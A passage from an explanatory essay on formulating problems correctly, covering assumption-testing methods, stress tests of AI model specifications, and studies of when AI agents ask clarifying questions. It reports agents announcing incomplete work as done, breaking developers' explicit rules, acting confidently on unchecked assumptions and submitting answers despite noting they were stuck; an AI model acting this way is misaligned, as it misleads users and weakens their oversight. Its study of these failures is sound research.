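- Write "must" for a firm requirement, because an agent may treat "should" as optional.
- Mark undecided questions as undecided, so that the agent does not settle them by itself.
- Say what the product will not do, and what should happen when something it depends on fails.
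- State how to check each requirement and what counts as finished, because agents sometimes announce that incomplete work is done.

Some developers thought part of this was unnecessary. One expected agents to keep documents consistent without help, and another saw little point in detailed delivery plans when a team just wants a first version to run.

In projects whose specifications scored in the top third, bug fixes made up 11.8 per cent of recorded code changes, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. The top third's code was also about 15 per cent less complex, but the number of bugs per thousand lines was much the same, at 0.235 in the top third and 0.248 in the bottom. Claudino and colleagues present these as associations that need further testing. The top projects typically had 12.5 contributors and the bottom ones had 3, and a larger team may both write better specifications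 and produce better code.

A bug is usually a failure to do what somebody intended, so even if good specifications reduce bug fixes, that wouldn't show that the team intended the right thing. A team could follow all 40 practices and precisely specify a product that nobody needs. The practices mainly help an agent build what the team has decided on, but they can also expose a wrong formulation when a developer tries to write down a limit or an exclusion and realises that nobody has thought about it.

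### Which checks can find a wrong formulation

The factory's rule that every machine needs a motor could have been lost at two points. The written description may include the rule but the program may leave it out, which is an encoding error. Or the description itself may leave it out, so that the program correctly encodes the wrong problem. The checks differ in which of these errors they can find.

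| Check | Rule missing only from the program | Rule missing from the description too |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the program runs | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the result with an answer worked out from the description | Finds it if the answers differ | Misses it |
| Audit the program against the description | Can find it | Misses it, unless the auditor happens to know about motors |
| Ask a planner which of two plans is better | Can find it | Can find it |
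| Learn from planners' corrections | Can find it | Can find it |

The last two checks involve someone who knows the factory. Similarly, a doctor who saw two patients with equal scores and very different illnesses might have objected to the software that predicted medical costs.

Asking someone to compare two plans takes little effort, but it works only if the developer picks a pair that can reveal a flaw in the objective. A good choice is to compare the plan that scores highest with what people do now, or with doing nothing. If the objective overrates any plans, the highest-scoring one is likely to be among them, and people already know what the alternative is like. Knox and colleagues' parked-car comparison is an example.

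A planner can see at once that three machines without motors are useless, but few people could judge a timetable for a whole city by looking at it. Boston's parents objected when they saw what the plan meant for their own children. A developer with a large plan will learn more by showing each group the part that affects them than by asking anyone to approve the whole.

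## Challenging the formulation before committing to it

A planner can reject three machines without motors because the flaw is visible in the plan. But a formulation also rests on beliefs that don't appear in the plan, such as why patients miss appointments, and anyone who shares a mistaken belief will approve a plan based on it. A team can look for these beliefs by having people argue for rival formulations or by looking for ways its current formulation could fail.

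It is best to challenge a formulation early. In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, Ralph Kilmann and Ian Mitroff argue that a consultant who arrives after an organisation has chosen a solution is more likely to help solve the wrong problem than one who arrives while people are still working out what is wrong. Once they have chosen a solution, people are committed to a definition of the problem and find it hard to reopen.

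### Opposed formulations as a remedy

In *Dialectical Decision Theory*, Mitroff and Frederick Betz had already proposed a remedy for Type III errors. Decision makers would develop two opposed formulations and have supporters of each debate them, an idea that goes back to Hegel. They thought the debate would put conflict over values to productive use and ensure at least minimal coverage of the problems people might choose to solve.

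A debate between two opposed formulations provides minimal coverage, because both can contain the same mistake. If the Air Force had held a debate in 1951 between supporters of two sets of overseas bases, neither side would have asked whether the bombers should fight from overseas.

The debate format came from Richard Mason, who tried it out in corporate planning. His *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* required a planning technique to expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and to suggest better ones. Mason, Mitroff and Jim Emshoff later turned the idea into a procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST).

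### Surfacing and testing assumptions, step by step

Staff at the invented hospital had agreed to offer transport or a new time to patients the model flags, and to double-book only those who do not confirm. Before the developer builds anything, the hospital uses SAST to test this plan in five steps, following the Institute for Manufacturing's short guide, *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*.

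Participants are split into groups of six to eight people who get on well with each other but see the problem differently from the other groups. At the hospital, one group defends the plan, one simply wants to fill the slots, and one wants to see patients sooner after their referral.

The groups meet separately, and each lists the people who could affect its plan or be affected by it, then writes down what it assumes about them. In *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann suggests writing down whatever would have to be true for the plan to be the best one, without yet asking whether it is true. This makes it easier to include assumptions that sound doubtful.

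**Rate them.** The group asks of each assumption whether it would matter if the opposite were true, and drops those that would make no difference. It rates the rest by importance and certainty. An assumption is most uncertain when the group thinks it equally likely to be true or false. The group defending the hospital's plan might produce this list:

| Assumption | Important? | Certain? | What to do |
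|---|---|---|---|
| Patients stay away mainly because of transport or timing | Yes | No | Ring a larger sample of them |
| Patients who do not reply will mostly not come | Yes | No | Send the messages for two weeks without double-booking |
| Doctors will not accept frequent clashes | Yes | Yes | Build the plan on it |
| Patients prefer texts to phone calls | No | No | Drop it |

**Debate.** A spokesperson for each group presents its ratings, and the others may ask only for clarification. Then everyone debates the combined list. Here the third group would challenge the first assumption, because many patients whom staff rang had forgotten the appointment or recovered. The hospital had expected its offers to raise attendance from 50 to 80 per cent. But if only one absent patient in five stayed away because of transport or timing, the offers could raise attendance to 60 per cent at most. On average,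 0.8 of every two patients would then go unseen, instead of 0.4.

**Synthesise.** People propose changes to the assumptions they still disagree about. Any they cannot settle become research questions, and the group lists what it knows and what it needs to find out. Once it has the answers, it holds a final debate and chooses a plan. The hospital might decide to shorten the wait for appointments first and reserve transport for patients who say they need it.

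The rating step can leave a team exposed to Type III errors, because a mistaken assumption that everyone considers important and certain becomes part of the plan's foundation and can get less scrutiny than one they disagree about. The guide's request for the evidence behind every key assumption partly addresses this. A team short of time should at least check the evidence for the assumptions it feels surest of.

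In 1979 Mitroff and Emshoff described how a drug company used the method. A cheaper generic drug threatened one of its products, and managers disagreed about whether to raise the price, lower it or leave it alone. A separate group argued for each option. Their lists showed that the groups assumed different things about whether doctors cared what a drug cost. That question is narrower than what to charge, and a company can investigate it.

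The case shows how SAST can turn a disagreement about what to do into a question of fact, but it includes no comparison with a company that didn't use SAST. *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) reports that the early field studies had no control groups and judged success by the opinions of the participants or the researchers. Most evidence for other problem structuring methods is weak in the same way. Unlike those methods, structured debate has also been tested many times in the laboratory.

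### Experiments on debate and devil's advocacy

The experiments mostly compare three ways of preparing a decision. In **dialectical inquiry**, people develop two plans from opposing assumptions and debate them. In **devil's advocacy**, someone criticises a plan but doesn't have to propose an alternative. In the **expert approach**, people just receive advice from specialist staff.

Richard Cosier, the main critic of dialectical inquiry, argued that people might not need a second plan to benefit from examining assumptions. If so, devil's advocacy would provide the same benefits with less work. In his laboratory studies, dialectical inquiry was at best no more effective than the alternatives. In one experiment, he compared it with devil's advocacy in three contexts and found no significant difference overall.

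In many of these studies, people working alone predicted a number, such as a share's price-to-earnings ratio, from a few financial figures, which has little resemblance to planning. Schweiger and Finger (1984) doubted that such studies had applied either method properly, and found signs that the order in which people received the material could affect the results.

Chanin and colleagues instead had 94 business students run 24 simulated companies for three simulated years. They randomly assigned six teams to each of four methods. Two of the methods avoid open conflict. In the nominal group technique, people write down ideas alone, then discuss them and vote. In the Delphi method, people submit plans without meeting and receive a summary of everyone's answers.

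| Method | Teams finishing in the top half | Average return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | 6 of 6 | 16.1% |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 of 6 | 13.8% |
| Nominal group technique | 2 of 6 | 13.6% |
| Delphi | 1 of 6 | 9.4% |

The dialectical teams beat the devil's advocacy teams on return on investment by about one and a half standard deviations. That is a very large effect, but an unreliable one, because each method had only six teams and they competed in the same markets, so one team's success came partly at the others' expense. Chanin and colleagues write that the dialectical teams did significantly better than the devil's advocacy teams on all five economic measures, but their figures meet the usual standard of significance on only three.

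Results from experiments with working managers are less dramatic. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared groups using the two methods with groups that simply sought agreement. Both methods led to better decisions and made managers re-examine their assumptions more, and neither method was better than the other. But members of the consensus groups accepted their group's decision more readily, which matters if the same people have to carry it out. With practice, all the groups made better decisions in less time.

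Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of challenge produced better recommendations than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not. The consensus groups seem to have wasted some of what their members knew.

Pooling the studies did not settle whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) combined the results statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) again found dialectical inquiry more effective, this time for long-term positioning in a business game, and also found that participants liked it better. There is more agreement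 that either method works better than relying on an expert, which is how *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) summarises the earlier research.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about Type III errors, because they measured how well people solved a problem that the experimenters had already formulated. A student running a simulated company knows that the aim is to make money, and someone predicting a share price knows which number to predict. There is still a reason to prefer dialectical inquiry for questioning the formulation itself, since someone who has to defend a rival formulation must state a different objective. A devil's advocate can criticise every figure in a plan without questioning its objective.

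### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is quicker than either method. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique. People often defend it by claiming that imagining an event has already happened makes someone 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

The claim comes from experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events that were either certain or uncertain, and set in either the past or the future. People wrote longer explanations and mentioned more specific incidents when an event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. The results therefore suggest telling a team that its plan has definitely failed, but the experiments did not test whether the reasons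 people gave were correct.

In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, participants who did a premortem on a university's plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than those who criticised it in other ways, such as by listing pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if a plan is worse than people think, but it does not show that the participants found the plan's real faults.

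An ordinary premortem may also produce reasons for failure unrelated to the formulation, such as late suppliers or staff illness. A team worried about a Type III error can instead imagine that the system has hit its target but the people who asked for it regret doing so. At the hospital, someone might then write that every slot was full and the sickest patients still had not come. The experiments did not test this version of the premortem.

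### Stress tests of published AI specifications

A group can debate a plan with twenty assumptions, but the specifications that AI companies publish for their models contain hundreds of rules. Two sensible rules can conflict in a situation that their writers did not consider. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts automatically.

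The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. They also generated versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

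Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. If six models strongly favoured a value (6) and six were neutral (3), the disagreement score would be 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

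Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so the more useful test compared five OpenAI models that shared one published specification, the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged whether the answers complied with it. In a random sample of scenarios, the judges faulted all five answers or found them ambiguous 1.1 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 5.1 per cent where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and to 9.7 per cent in the most disputed scenarios. If five very different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, when a risky request had a possible research use, a rule about assuming good intentions conflicted with the safety rules, so both helping and refusing broke a rule.

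Zhang and colleagues give examples of contradictions but do not count them, so the 70,000 disagreements are not a count of faults in a specification. The judges also had trouble with the text, and any two agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. One approved a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution, since nothing in it was false, while another considered the omission itself inaccurate. Such a disagreement is useful because it shows the specification's writers a word they need to define.

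### Checking the text instead of the behaviour

Comparing models' answers can miss a contradiction in a specification if every model resolves it in the same way. Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the specification, such as differences in training. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the specification's text directly in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*.

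They split the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. Checking every pair would have required more than 80,000 comparisons, so they grouped related rules of equal authority into 32 sets. A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched each set for conflicts five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a specific situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

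Two human reviewers confirmed five of the 13 reported conflicts. In one, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. OpenAI's specification team responded positively to the reports and began internal discussions.

Without the requirement to prove each conflict, the same model searching the same groups of rules reported 221 conflicts, of which the reviewers confirmed three. When the researchers gave the model the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, and none was real. Most of the false alarms among the 221 were conflicts that the document resolved, for example through an exception, a worked example or its ranking of rules by authority. A team reviewing its own specification can likewise ask anyone who claims that two rules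 conflict to name a case where they do.

At least one of the five confirmed conflicts looks doubtful. One rule lets the model be polite to avoid hurting someone who worries about their appearance, and another forbids flattery. A model can obey both by not using the permission. The study also can't show how many conflicts the search missed.

### Giving one brief to several people

An ordinary project can use a cheaper test. The client gives the same brief to three or more people or AI models working separately. Each writes down the objective, how to measure it, the options, the constraints and what lies outside the problem. Someone then compares the formulations and works out what each would recommend in a few realistic cases. Given "AI to reduce missed appointments", one person might maximise filled slots and another might minimise the number of patients seen too late. The client then learns,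 before paying for either approach, that the brief did not specify which objective to pursue. The client needs to resolve only the differences that would change the recommendation.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a version of this test at Cisco. Several models from different companies read the same definition of a category such as harassment and label the same conversations. A disagreement points to a gap in the definition, so an AI system drafts a ruling to close it, a person reviews the ruling, and the models label the conversations again. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every thousand conversations when given one-paragraph definitions, while leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 when given the detailed definitions.

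Agreement of this kind shows that a definition is clear, but a clear definition can still be wrong. If someone had ruled that all criticism of politicians counts as harassment, the models could have applied that rule very consistently. Berlin and Swanda leave it to people to decide what each category should mean.

They also insist on models from different companies, because models from one family share biases. Suppose a problem can be formulated in only two ways, and each of three models has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.343), or about 7 per cent. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the chance remains 30 per cent. Real models fall in between, and even models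 from different companies are trained on many of the same textbooks. Several could easily mistake the workshop with the rolls of material for the same standard cutting problem.

People can also agree on a formulation because they were all given the same wrong question. If Kimball's engineer had put his question about truncated samples to five statisticians, all five might have given him the same reprint. Comparing formulations reveals ambiguous briefs, but his question was clear and addressed the wrong problem. At least one of the five would have had to see where the numbers came from to catch that error.

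### When dissent becomes a ritual

An organisation can stage a challenge to a plan without anyone sincerely opposing it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that someone playing devil's advocate cannot make others think the way a real dissenter can. As The Decision Lab's *Devil's Advocacy* summarises the reasoning, nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending, whereas a sincere opponent is committed to the view. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* lists research in which formal devil's advocacy sometimes did harm by making people more confident in the explanation they already preferred. A team whose plan survives a weak challenge may believe it has tested the plan.

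This conflicts with the experiments in which devil's advocacy improved decisions, but both findings can be true, since a critic in an experiment has no boss to please and no colleagues who are tired of the exercise. The safest approach is to find people who really do favour another formulation and give them time to develop it. SAST can do this if the organiser forms groups around views that people already hold. But an organiser can push disagreement too far. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) conclude from earlier studies that disagreement before a discussion improves a group's decision, but that the benefit quickly disappears as the conflict becomes more intense.

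Making the exercise compulsory does not solve the problem. A 2004 US law requires intelligence analysts to use structured techniques of this kind. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, also reports a survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third of whom said they never used such techniques. Analysts were more likely to use them if they had been trained in them and thought them valuable, while time pressure made no detectable difference. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in a study for RAND, found that the agencies do not systematically evaluate whether the techniques work. Any organisation can make a simple start by recording what each challenge changed. If ten reviews in a row have changed nothing, it is more likely that the reviews have become a formality than that the plans were all excellent.

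### Assumptions that nobody in the room can imagine

Even a sincere debate can only examine assumptions that somebody thinks of. Three groups of hospital staff might argue for a day without suspecting that some patients never received their appointment letters. A premortem has the same limit. A language model can suggest more assumptions, but they are likely to be the ones that people usually write about.

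Kilmann and Mitroff's answer is to choose the participants carefully. For the slow lifts, they would have put engineers, psychologists, interior decorators and some of the people waiting into separate groups, so that each group could define the problem before hearing the others. They admit that this is too much trouble for a simple problem with minor consequences. The method still depends on the organiser guessing which kinds of people might see something new.

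People will notice some assumptions only when they look at the situation itself. Somebody who spent an afternoon tracing ten missed appointments back to the referral could discover the lost letters, even if nobody had thought to ask about them. The hospital could also try its plan in one clinic for a month. If attendance hardly rises among patients who accept the offer of transport, something on the list is wrong or missing, and the hospital will have learned this before buying transport for every clinic.

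## Having the AI system ask what is meant

Someone who types a request to an AI agent usually wants a result the same day, which leaves no time for a month-long trial like one a hospital might run in a single clinic. The quickest way for the agent to avoid solving the wrong problem is then to ask what the user means. But questions take up the user's time, and an agent that asked about every detail could be slower than doing the work by hand.

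### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a request has two possible readings, A and B, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to A being right. Acting on the right reading is worth 10 to the user, acting on the wrong one is worth −20, and having to answer a question is worth −1.

- **Act on A at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **Ask, then act:** 10 − 1 = 9

The agent should ask, even though its guess would be right four times out of five. But suppose a wrong guess would still be worth 9, perhaps because the user could quickly correct the result. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is more than asking is worth. The agent should now act without asking because the answer matters much less, even though it is just as unsure as before.

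In general, an agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the value a wrong guess would lose, is greater than the value lost by asking. Asking loses 1 here, so the agent should ask in the first case, where the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 30 = 6, but not in the second, where it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. When a wrong guess would lose 30, the agent should ask unless it is more than about 97 per cent sure of its guess.

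Sometimes a third option does fairly well under both readings. If it is worth 9.5 either way, it beats asking, which is worth at most 10 − 1 = 9. The user may also be unable to answer. If only half of the questions get a usable answer and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6. That is still better than the 4 from guessing without asking, but by 2 instead of 5.

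The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.8 expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 from acting at once. So it skips the question and gets 4 on average.

### Machines that are unsure of their objective

An ordinary optimiser treats its encoded objective as certain. In the example, it gives reading A a probability of 1, so acting at once appears to be worth 10 and asking only 9. It can have a reason to ask about the state of a road or a warehouse, but never about whether it has the right objective.

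A machine that uses inverse reward design has a reason to ask about its objective, because it treats the written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. The delivery robot in the earlier example lost 1 point per metre and did not know whether the penalty for crossing a flower bed was 0, 5 or 50 points, so it went round and lost 10. Suppose the three penalties are equally likely and the robot can ask the gardener, losing 1 point for the question. If the answer is 0 or 5, it crosses and loses 2 or 7 points, including 2 for the distance. If the answer is 50, it goes round and loses 10. Its average loss is 6.3 points, or 7.3 with the question, compared with 10 for always going round and an average of 20.3 for crossing without asking.

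A machine of this kind also has a reason to stop when its user objects, because the objection is evidence about the objective. But if the gardener mainly minds the noise, a robot that considers only flower beds will ask only about those, and an honest answer won't reveal the main problem.

Most language-model agents have no explicit list of possible objectives with a probability for each. Researchers therefore study whether the agents ask what is meant, what questions they ask, and whether asking improves the result.

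### Asking only when the answer would change the design

Engineers use topology optimisation to decide where to put a limited amount of material so that a part deforms as little as possible under its load. Published examples often leave out details such as exactly where the load acts or how wide a support is. *Consequence-Guided Clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses the term "reading" for each complete way of filling in these details. Its method computes a design for every reading and then calculates how each design would perform under the other readings. It accepts a design if, under every reading still open, the part deforms at most 5 per cent more than the best known design. If no design passes, the method asks a question, choosing the one that would leave the smallest worst-case loss if it received its least helpful answer.

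One task did not specify the height or width of a load, so it could be read in six ways. If the user specified only the width, the best available design could still give 671 per cent more under the load than it should, compared with less than 0.1 per cent in the worst case if the user specified only the height. The method therefore asked only about the height.

Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 tasks with 134 readings, treating each reading in turn as the intended one and simulating correct answers. In 26 tasks, the design for the default reading failed under at least one other reading. Asking about every open detail took 188 questions and the new method took 105, not counting a few that they always asked, such as the direction of a load. A simpler version that checked only the default design took 117. Most of the saving therefore came from checking whether an answer mattered, and little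 from having more designs to choose from. Choosing questions by the type of detail, without calculating consequences, took 143 questions and still led to the acceptance of 15 designs that failed under a reading that was still open.

The method uses the worst case rather than probabilities, so it may ask about a very unlikely reading, but it does not depend on an agent's confidence being accurate. It saves the user time but needs more computation, about 4.6 extra design calculations for each question avoided. Where answers are quick and easy to get, Yang and Wang recommend asking every question. Their check covers only the listed readings, and a design can pass on all of those and fail badly on one just outside the list.

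### Questioning a client during a consulting project

Real projects do not come with a list of possible interpretations. OR-License tests eleven models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, which came from ten industries and were worth $3.68 million in total. Each model receives the client's original brief and data and can ask up to 200 questions at any stage.

Wang and colleagues simulated the client using language models and a fixed catalogue of business facts. The simulated client reveals at most three new facts per answer and refuses to give modelling advice. Hidden checks then test whether the model's solution is feasible (it meets every requirement) and compare its quality with that of the solution that human experts delivered and the real client accepted.

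The models' feasible solutions were about as good as the experts', but only 45 to 88 per cent of deliveries were feasible. Grok 4.6 scored 87 per cent of the experts' total when infeasible deliveries counted as zero, and those deliveries accounted for about six-sevenths of its shortfall. The quality comparison may overstate the models' performance because it covers only the tasks that each model got right, which may have been easier.

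The software that runs the model also affects the results. These figures were measured with the models running in Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues switched to Codex, the share of feasible deliveries rose from 85 to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 63 to 37 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Experts sorted the models' errors into eight categories by where each error began. Six cover errors in formulating the problem: misunderstanding it, or misrepresenting the decisions, the fixed constraints, how things change over time, the uncertainty or the objective. Errors of implementation and delivery are not formulation errors, while errors in handling the data can be either kind. Reading the wrong column is a coding slip, but treating a list of measurement points as particle sizes, as Kimball's engineer did, changes the problem.

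The mix of errors varied a great deal between models. Fixed constraints made up 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's errors, while the objective and the uncertainty together made up 71 per cent of Muse Spark 1.3's. Implementation made up about a third of the errors for GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3.

The models could have prevented or corrected many of these errors by asking the client, but they asked between 87 and 98 per cent of their questions before writing any code to solve the problem. Of these early questions, 11 to 37 per cent led to a confirmed solution to some difficulty. The rate was about 56 per cent for the questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked once it had a partial solution, and 71 per cent for those Hy4 preview asked when it had a complete solution that had not yet passed its own checks.

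This supports RAND's old advice to return to the brief when early results look odd. However, the comparison is biased towards late questions, because Wang and colleagues count a question as a success only if it addresses a specific difficulty and a later result confirms the fix. An early question that prevents an error leaves no difficulty to fix, so it does not count. The late questions were also few, and the models probably asked them after detecting a problem.

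The simulated client is more reliable than real clients, who forget things, contradict their colleagues and change their minds. When experts tested it on ordinary questions, 95 per cent of its replies were complete, accurate and within its role.

### Good answers that do not improve the result

An agent can ask a sensible question and get a correct answer without producing a better result. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Each specification sets out the conditions that a program's input can be assumed to meet and those that its output must meet.

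In one condition, a model worked directly from the task description. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first asked a simulated developer questions, with a limit of either three or ten, and then wrote a clearer description for the model to work from. Sonnet 4.6 also simulated the developer, which had the reference answer and the tests and could explain them in words but not share the code.

| Model that wrote the specification | Correct without questions | Correct with up to 3 questions | Correct with up to 10 questions |
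|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

The largest gain was 6.3 percentage points, and two of the four pairings did worse with the larger allowance of questions than with none. In the best case with up to three questions, GPT-5.6 solved 24 tasks it had previously got wrong and failed 12 it had previously got right. None of the changes is statistically significant, so the gains and losses could be due to chance.

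Sonnet 4.6's results suggest one way an answer can fail to help. With up to three questions, the number of its specifications that were valid Lean fell from 162 to 147, but the share of valid ones that were correct rose from 70 to 74 per cent. The answers may have helped it understand the tasks but also given it more to express in Lean, where it then made errors. Allaham and colleagues caution that the two percentages cover different sets of tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. They did not compare their questions with a simpler set, such as the same three questions for every task.

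### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The procedure in that experiment told the model to ask, but an agent in ordinary use has to notice for itself when it needs to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this on 150 database tasks and 150 software tasks. They planted 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task. About 42 per cent were missing details, 36 per cent were ambiguous requests and 22 per cent were contradictions. In one example of a missing detail, the request was to count "quick pit stops" but did not say how short a quick stop is. The agent could question a simulated person, who gave the answer recorded for a gap if the question addressed it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

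| Model | Database tasks solved, all details given | Database tasks solved, agent must ask | Software tasks solved, all details given | Software tasks solved, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The falls are large partly because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a typical task in about 14 per cent of attempts (0.61⁴). A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which would happen about 36 per cent of the time, close to the actual result of 39 per cent. An agent that fills three of the four gaps may still be useful to someone who can correct the fourth.

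Many gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the request but not the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent. This is stronger evidence against asking every question at the start than the success rates in OR-License, because Trinh and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed what the agent could see.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed a gap and instead acted confidently on wrong assumptions, like the agent that gives reading A a probability of 0.99. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Gemini found many gaps in the database tasks but asked broad questions, only 36 per cent of which addressed a gap.

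Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that addressed a planted gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks that it had not seen in training. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. All these models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current agents ask. But newer models in OR-License still asked most of their questions too early to draw on what they would learn from doing the work.

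### Which questions users can answer

An agent may notice that information is missing but ask a question the user can't answer. Someone who reports a software bug can say which version of Python they use, but probably not which would be best. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and had different models question a simulated user who had the full report. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug.

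| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model regained three-quarters of the performance lost to missing information. It led GPT-5 by three bugs out of 250, so the two did about equally well, but the trained model asked 41 per cent fewer questions. It also asked more often for details of the error, which an earlier part of the study had linked most closely to success.

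Even so, the full report contained answers to only about 37 per cent of the questions from either model. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering what the coding agent has to read. When they trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4 per cent of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. But 34 per cent of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led the agent to fix 29.6 per cent. Removing the reward clearly reduced the number of bugs fixed, but unanswerable questions alone don't explain the size of the drop.

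### Misread intent in real coding sessions

All of these experiments used simulated users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and checked samples by hand.

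In 27 per cent of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more content as the user scrolled. An incomplete or ambiguous request helped cause 44 per cent of these misreadings (about 12 per cent of all episodes), and a good question from the agent might have prevented many of them.

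Asking questions would have helped less with the most common problem, which was the agent breaking a rule that the developer had explicitly stated. This happened in 38 per cent of episodes, and in about three-quarters of those the agent failed to follow a clear instruction. That is about 28 per cent of all episodes, more than twice as many as the misreadings that came from unclear requests. Some of the broken rules were requests to stop asking for confirmation, which shows that developers find questions burdensome. The shares are approximate because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72 per cent of the time.

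Most of the damage was small, and in about 90 per cent of episodes the developer lost only effort and trust. But in 91 per cent of the cases where the log showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected, so that protection depends on someone watching. The study also misses problems that developers silently corrected or never noticed, and it covers only people who let others read their sessions.

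### Premises the agent could check for itself

An agent may be mistaken about something it could look up without asking anyone. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. For each run, human annotators, working from a language model's draft, identified the decisive error and its cause. The most common cause, at 31 per cent, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its environment.

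In one run, an agent tried to create a shared folder with "sudo", a command that gives a user extra privileges. The system could not find the command, which meant only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else. It could have tested its permissions in one step.

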